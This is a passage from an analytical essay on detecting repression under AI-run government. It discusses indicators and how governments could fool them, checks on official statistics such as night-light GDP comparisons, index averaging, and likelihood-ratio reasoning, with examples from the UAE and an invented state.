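The first comparison is promising because 50 Emirati bodies are building agents and will probably move at different speeds. Suppose the share of wrong refusals that people overturn fell from 30% to 15% at the early adopters and from 30% to 28% at the late ones. The early adopters' larger drop, by 13 percentage points, would suggest that automation had made decisions harder to challenge. But the early adopters might have chosen simpler services, so researchers would have to compare similar ones. Only the government could give them the data.

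A fall in the number of officials would be weak evidence by itself. The UAE says it wants to train its 80,000 federal employees, and a government could also employ fewer clerks because people no longer needed forms stamped. The number of police and soldiers, and whether they could still refuse an order, would be more relevant to the argument, but governments rarely publish much about either.

Two elections will provide some evidence that researchers can observe without special access. The next election for the UAE's Federal National Council is due in 2027, midway through the two-year programme. If the rulers let every adult citizen vote or gave the council power over laws while they automated the government, that would count against the theory. Albania's next parliamentary election is due in 2029. If Rama's party lost and handed over power, along with control of any AI systems the state was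 using by then, that would show Albanians could still replace their government.

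## Combining the indicators: what each one catches and how it can be fooled

Elections show whether people can replace their government, but they are held years apart, and a government could automate a great deal between them. Until the next election, researchers would have to combine several weaker indicators. The table compares the main ones from earlier sections. A false alarm is a reading that suggests repression where there is none. Repression here includes both suppression and prevention.

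| Indicator | What it observes | What could cause a false alarm | What could make it miss repression | How often it updates | Does the government control the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings (V-Dem) | Specialists' judgement of elections, courts and freedoms | Experts all become more pessimistic | Officials target a few people whom no expert knows | Yearly | No, but it can limit what experts learn |
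| Advance security alerts | Whether analysts hear of protests beforehand | A contented or small country has few protests | A march goes ahead without its best organisers | Monthly | No, but analysts rely partly on official sources |
| List experiments | Opinions people hide when asked directly | People undercount items on longer lists | People do not trust the survey's anonymity | With each survey | No, but it can ban surveys or trace answers |
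| Disclosure experiments | Whether support survives news of repression | Respondents guess what researchers want | Outsiders do not know what to disclose | With each survey | No, but it can hide the facts |
| Benefits by political status | Whether equally poor households get equal treatment | Records leave out real differences in need | Auditors do not know whom the police watch | Whenever auditors get the records | Yes |
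| Protest after a shock | How many people protest when wages stop, for example | Faster help removes the grievance | People protest about wages but no longer about who governs | Only after a shock | Partly, through censorship |
| Security spending, arrests and services | Whether money moves from services to control | Crime rises, or services become cheaper | Surveillance becomes cheap | Yearly | Mostly |
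| Test messages | Whether political requests get worse treatment | The requests differ in some practical way | The system recognises the tests | Within weeks | No, but it can demand verified identities |
| Fresh review of refusals | Mistakes that appeals never correct | Reviewers disagree about borderline cases | The harm comes from delays or investigations | As often as reviewers get files | Yes |
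| Public accusations against officials | Whether outsiders can expose wrongdoing | There is little wrongdoing to expose | Officials tolerate small scandals and block large ones | Continuously | Partly |

The indicators closest to individual decisions (benefits by political status and fresh reviews) require records that only the government holds. Outsiders can use most of the others without its permission.

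Two indicators work well together if they give wrong results for different reasons. For example, a contented public causes a false alarm in the security alerts but not in a list experiment.

### When indicators disagree

*A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Baron, Blair and colleagues, 2024) compares V-Dem's ratings with Little and Meng's index of easily observed facts. In Turkey the two measures moved together from 2000 to about 2012. V-Dem's score then fell so far that only five other countries declined as much, while Little and Meng's index stayed at roughly its old level until 2020. In Brazil the measures moved in opposite directions after 2016, and by 2020 democracy there was at its worst since 2000 on V-Dem's ratings but at its best on Little and Meng's index.

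Baron and colleagues used a database of political events to find out why the two scores differed. In Turkey, it recorded many events in 2013, when the government violently repressed protests over urban development, and in 2016, when it arrested opponents after a failed coup. Neither crackdown lifted a term limit or banned an opposition party, so the index of observable facts did not register them. Averaging the two scores would have hidden the difference that gave researchers a reason to investigate.

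This event database counts a successful coup and a crackdown on a single protest as one event each, so its yearly totals are a poor measure of severity.

### Checking whether the good outcomes are real

Researchers also need to check that an AI-run government delivers the prosperity it reports. Governments normally produce their own economic statistics, and all governments have a reason to exaggerate.

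Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth with the light that satellites record at night. Places usually get brighter as their economies grow, and a government cannot easily fake the view from space. In simplified form, he estimated

ln(GDP) = *β* × ln(lights) + *γ* × autocracy × ln(lights) + other factors.

If *γ* is zero, the same increase in light goes with the same increase in reported GDP under every kind of government. Martinez found that *γ* was positive, meaning autocracies reported more growth for the same increase in light. The study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* The main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, which turns a true rate of 2% into a reported 2.7%.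 An economy that really grew by 49% over 20 years would appear to have grown by 70%.

Deliberate exaggeration explains the gap between autocracies' reported growth and their night-time light better than the possibility that their growth produces less light. An earlier version of the work, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), found that differences in industry, urbanisation, access to electricity and statistical capacity did not explain the gap. The gap was larger in years of low growth and in the year before an election. It appeared in investment and government spending, for which statisticians rely on the state's own information, but not in private consumption or trade, which household surveys and trading partners can help check. An innocent difference in lighting would be unlikely to follow this pattern.

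The size of the exaggeration is less certain. The earlier version used data up to 2008 and estimated that the most authoritarian governments inflated growth by 15% to 30%. Its correction removed the United Arab Emirates from the 20 fastest-growing economies of the period. But the correction relies on a pattern across many autocracies, so it does not show that Emirati officials falsified anything.

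Satellite measurements are also imperfect. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, warn against applying one relationship between light and GDP everywhere, because it varies with the period, the satellite, and the size and urbanization of the area. In American counties, GDP rose when the lit area expanded, but extra brightness in places that were already lit was almost no help in predicting GDP. The older satellites, on which Martinez mainly relied, blur the light and cannot register further brightening in the brightest places, according to separate work by Gibson. In a city as bright as Dubai, accurately reported growth could therefore look exaggerated. Martinez's main result held when he allowed for this limit, but it describes the average autocracy, so it is less reassuring about Dubai.

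Evidence on whether China overstates its growth is mixed. Martinez found substantial exaggeration in an earlier version of the paper. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, in a 2017 article for the New York Fed, used night lights to decide how much weight to give bank lending, electricity and rail freight, and found no sign that China had overstated its growth since 2012. Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?*, found that official growth had closely matched other economic data since 2020 but had been implausibly smooth before then. Their alternative measure of growth fell by 5 percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015, while the official rate hardly moved.

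Both studies rely partly on official figures. The New York Fed article matches its measure to official growth before 2012, and Barcelona and colleagues trust the official long-run trend. Both methods are good at detecting a hidden slump, but a government that added the same amount to its growth rate every year might pass both tests.

An AI boom could make night lights a worse check on official economic figures. American lights have been getting dimmer while the economy grows. If software doubled the output of offices that were already lit, satellites would detect no change, and an honest government would appear to have inflated its figures. Researchers would need other outside evidence. CSIS's *Measurement Muddle* describes how some experts studying Russia use trading partners' records and follow oil tankers by satellite.

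### When the same AI runs the services and counts the results

Trading partners can check a country's exports, but not whether its benefits office pays people on time. That information increasingly comes from the systems that deliver the service. The UAE's federal statistics office, FCSC, describes its new data platform with the phrase "AI produces, humans validate" in its *Strategic Intelligence Report* (2026). In January it signed an agreement with the AI company Presight to help develop the platform (Presight, 2026). *How AI-powered census data helps Abu Dhabi build best place to live* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi has replaced its once-a-decade census with administrative records that AI tools combine.

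Records are cheaper and more current than a census, and people do not have to answer the same questions twice. But when statistics come from a service's own records, one mistake can affect both the service and the evidence about it. Suppose 10,000 households need help and an AI system wrongly closes 1,000 of their cases. If the statistics office counts open cases as households in need, measured poverty falls by 10%, and people checking the calculation would find no error in it.

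Outsiders may not be able to examine the records behind the published figures. A paper for the *2026 IAOS Conference* (2026) describes Bayaan AI, a platform from Abu Dhabi's statistics office that answers questions in ordinary language. Its models can use only approved statistics, not the underlying individual records. This protects privacy, but it means a researcher could not use Bayaan to find the 1,000 households.

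A household survey could find them if interviewers chose addresses without using the benefits database and an independent body processed the answers. Oman has just run what Muscat Daily's *Oman conducts world’s first AI-Powered household income and expenditure survey* (2026) calls the first AI-powered survey of its kind. Using AI in a survey need not be a problem if someone outside the government can obtain the answers and repeat the analysis. Private data can help too. Martinez cites research by the economist Alberto Cavallo, who used online shop prices to expose manipulated inflation figures in Argentina.

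Independent statisticians also need protection. The Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census after they produced unwelcome results. A government that controlled an AI statistician could instead change the AI's instructions, and few people would need to know about the change.

Democracies also produce bad statistics. UK Parliament's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026) describes how important British data, including the Labour Force Survey, became unreliable amid a toxic culture among senior managers. But members of parliament investigated in public, and both the National Statistician and the chair of the body that oversees official statistics stepped down during the inquiry. Public investigation of this kind is a form of contestation, so a country that loses contestation may also lose the means of checking whether its reported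 prosperity is real.

### Why welfare and contestation need separate scores

Suppose researchers have verified the outcomes and want to put them in an index with political freedom. One country scores 0.95 for welfare and 0.15 for contestation, and another scores 0.55 for both. Their arithmetic means are equal:

(0.95 + 0.15) ÷ 2 = (0.55 + 0.55) ÷ 2 = 0.55.

A geometric mean multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, which gives a lower result than a simple average when the scores are unequal. The first country gets √(0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 0.38, while the second still gets 0.55.

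The geometric mean is better at revealing a country that is rich and unfree, but gains in welfare can still offset losses in contestation. If a country's welfare score rose from 0.6 to 0.9 while its contestation score fell by a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.3, its geometric mean would still rise from 0.49 to 0.52. Publishing the two scores side by side keeps the loss visible.

The CORDA index, a pilot from 2026, shows how much the choice of average can matter. It scores 27 countries on how vulnerable they are to AI-driven democratic decline, with higher scores for safer countries. It has five drivers:

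- economic inequality, including governments' falling dependence on income tax
- the information environment
- elite defection, meaning a breakdown in the usual relations among powerful groups
- the state's capacity to regulate AI
- polarisation

CORDA averages the drivers arithmetically, and scores run from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark. New Zealand ranks 10th but falls to 19th with geometric averaging, because its polarisation score is relatively weak. Other changes to the method, such as different weights or ways of filling gaps, hardly affected the ranking.

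Which rank is more suitable depends on whether one assumes that strong institutions can make up for polarisation (the arithmetic version) or that one serious weakness can undermine the rest (the geometric version). Readers who see all five scores can decide which assumption suits their question.

The index also does not penalise countries for missing indicators. If eight indicators scored 70 and two scored 20, the average would be 60. A government could raise the average to 70 by not publishing the two low indicators. CORDA limits how much data may be missing, which makes this harder but not impossible. It would be safer to report a range by calculating the score with the worst plausible values for the missing indicators and again with the best.

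CORDA's biggest gap for AI-mediated governance, which its creators acknowledge, is that its driver for state capacity leaves out AI inside the executive branch. The driver covers AI that develops faster than regulators can respond, but a government could hand half its administration to AI agents without directly changing it. The creators want to add this risk later but say it is hard to measure because so much depends on how a government uses the system. CORDA is also meant to estimate vulnerability, so even a complete version would not show whether a government was already repressing people.

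### A combined test of an invented state

Evidence about repression can be combined without mixing in welfare. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio:

chance of the evidence if the state represses dissent ÷ chance of the evidence if it does not.

A ratio above 1 raises the estimated probability of repression, and one below 1 lowers it. State E, an invented example, introduced AI administration two years ago and reports excellent services. Researchers start at even odds that it represses dissent, then collect three pieces of evidence.

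| Evidence | Chance if the state represses dissent | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts lower their rating of free expression | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| An event database records more repression | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| A list experiment with a placebo finds no hidden opposition | 72% | 90% | 0.8 |

The list experiment is only mildly reassuring, because frightened people might give false answers on the list too. If the indicators are independent, the odds are

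1 × 3 × 2 × 0.8 = 4.8,

and the probability of repression is 4.8 ÷ 5.8 ≈ 83%.

Independence here means that, once we know whether the state represses dissent, knowing one indicator's result doesn't help us predict the others. Indicators often aren't independent in this sense. Democratic Erosion Consortium's *DEED ACE Codebook v7* (2025) lists students' case studies and Freedom House's country reports as sources for a later version of the event database that Baron and colleagues used. V-Dem's experts can read the same reports. If Freedom House wrongly reported a crackdown in State E, both indicators could give a false alarm.

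The second ratio must therefore account for the first result. Suppose that once the experts have lowered their rating, the database records more repression 80% of the time in repressive states and 64% of the time in others. Its ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.64 = 1.25 instead of 2. If the database only repeated what the experts had read, its ratio would be 1.

| Assumption | Final odds | Probability of repression |
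|---|---|---|
| Independent indicators | 4.8 | 83% |
| Partly shared sources | 3.0 | 75% |
| The database adds nothing new | 2.4 | 71% |
| Independent indicators, but starting at a probability of 10% | 0.53 | 35% |

The starting odds affect the result more than the shared source does. Even odds might be fair for a state with a recent history of arresting critics but far too high for one with free courts and competitive elections. Nobody has measured these likelihood ratios for AI-run governments either, so the result can only be as good as the judgement used to estimate them. The calculation is still useful because people who disagree have to say which number they would change.

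In the same way, agreement between indicators can be less reassuring when they share sources. If a government closed the only human rights group that collected reports of arrests, experts and event databases could both miss the next crackdown, and their agreement would be very little evidence that there hadn't been one.

The strength of evidence also depends on who controls it. If State E announced that 95% of residents were satisfied, the ratio would be close to 1, because a repressive government and a free one could both publish that figure. Records showing that critics waited twice as long for permits would be much stronger evidence, since governments seldom invent data that makes them look bad.

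With the probability of repression at 83%, the most useful next step would be a test that draws on a separate source, such as matched messages to the government's assistant. Suppose this test finds worse treatment of political requests in 75% of repressive states and 15% of others. If it found worse treatment in State E, the probability would rise to 96%. If it didn't, the probability would fall to 59%, which is still too high to dismiss.

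### How a government could game the indicators

Once a government knows which indicators outsiders use, it can try to improve the readings without giving people more freedom, for example by staging criticism. Suppose residents write 1,000 critical posts a month and censors delete 400 of them, a removal rate of 40%. If the government then uses AI to write another 9,000 mildly critical posts and leaves them all up, the rate falls to 4%. Experts who read the posts might also conclude that debate had become livelier. Governments already fabricate posts, as King and colleagues documented in China. Researchers can avoid being misled by submitting their own posts, or by following the same group of independent critics from before the system began.

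A government could also score well by tolerating only harmless complaints. The prevention index needs only one flagged protest a month, so a government could get a perfect score for tolerance by letting a loyal trade union hold one announced march a month about bus fares while blocking every march against the ruling party. An agency could likewise be generous with appeals about parking fines and strict with appeals about permits for new political groups. Researchers should therefore report protest and appeal results by subject.

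Curated access would be harder to notice. Suppose 5 of 50 government bodies treat critics unfairly, and the government invites researchers to inspect any records they like at 10 bodies of its choosing. It can pick all 10 from the other 45. If the researchers picked the 10 at random, they would have about a 69% chance of including at least one of the five. If the government refuses to let them choose, they should therefore be less confident in a good result, however open the chosen bodies were.

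Auditors could make gaming harder by publishing their general method but keeping the wording and timing of their test messages secret, and changing both each year. Too much secrecy would be unfair to an honest government, which needs to know what standard it must meet, so auditors should publish each set of tests after using it.

The most robust indicators are those a government can improve only by giving people some real power. For example, a government might let independent opponents register a party, raise money and win the mayor's office just to impress foreign observers, but the opponents would still hold that office.

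### What to measure before the AI system starts

Many of these tests depend on a comparison with the past. If reviewers found that 10% of an AI system's refusals were wrong, they could not tell whether automation had doubled an old error rate of 5% or halved one of 20%. Some of the evidence would also be impossible to collect later, after officials had left and offices had deleted their files. Before deployment, an independent body should therefore record:

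- **Decisions on real cases.** Reviewers should decide a random sample of both refusals and approvals again, and keep the files so that they can run the same cases through the new system.
- **Treatment of critics.** Researchers should send matched messages to the human officials whom the AI will replace, since the officials may already be biased.
- **Private opinion.** At least two rounds of list experiments, with placebos and direct questions, would show how much the answers change without any new system.
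- **Protest after past shocks.** This means archiving social media posts and records of unpaid wages, closures and deaths in custody before anyone deletes them.
- **Officials' discretion.** Interviews and case files can show how often staff bend a harsh rule or decline to carry out an instruction, which the logs of a later AI system could not reveal about the past.
- **Official statistics.** The old surveys should continue alongside the new system for several years.

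The last point is already urgent in the UAE, where the statistics office is rebuilding the GDP figures for 2010 to 2026 while the government automates its work. Such revisions are routine, and the new figures may well be better. But if the office did not keep the old series and explain the changes, nobody could separate automation's effect on growth from the effect of the new method. Federal bodies that have not yet switched to AI agents could still collect most of the other baselines.

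A government that switches its offices to AI in stages should decide the order by lottery. Early and late offices would then differ only by chance at the start, so a later gap between them in appeals or wrongful refusals would be much easier to interpret.

Before seeing any results, researchers should write down their likelihood ratios and the readings that would make them ask for the system to be suspended. Otherwise they could adjust the numbers until they got the answer they expected. They can keep this plan secret from the government by publishing only a cryptographic hash of it, a short code calculated from the document. When they release the plan later, anyone can recalculate the code and check that the text has not changed.
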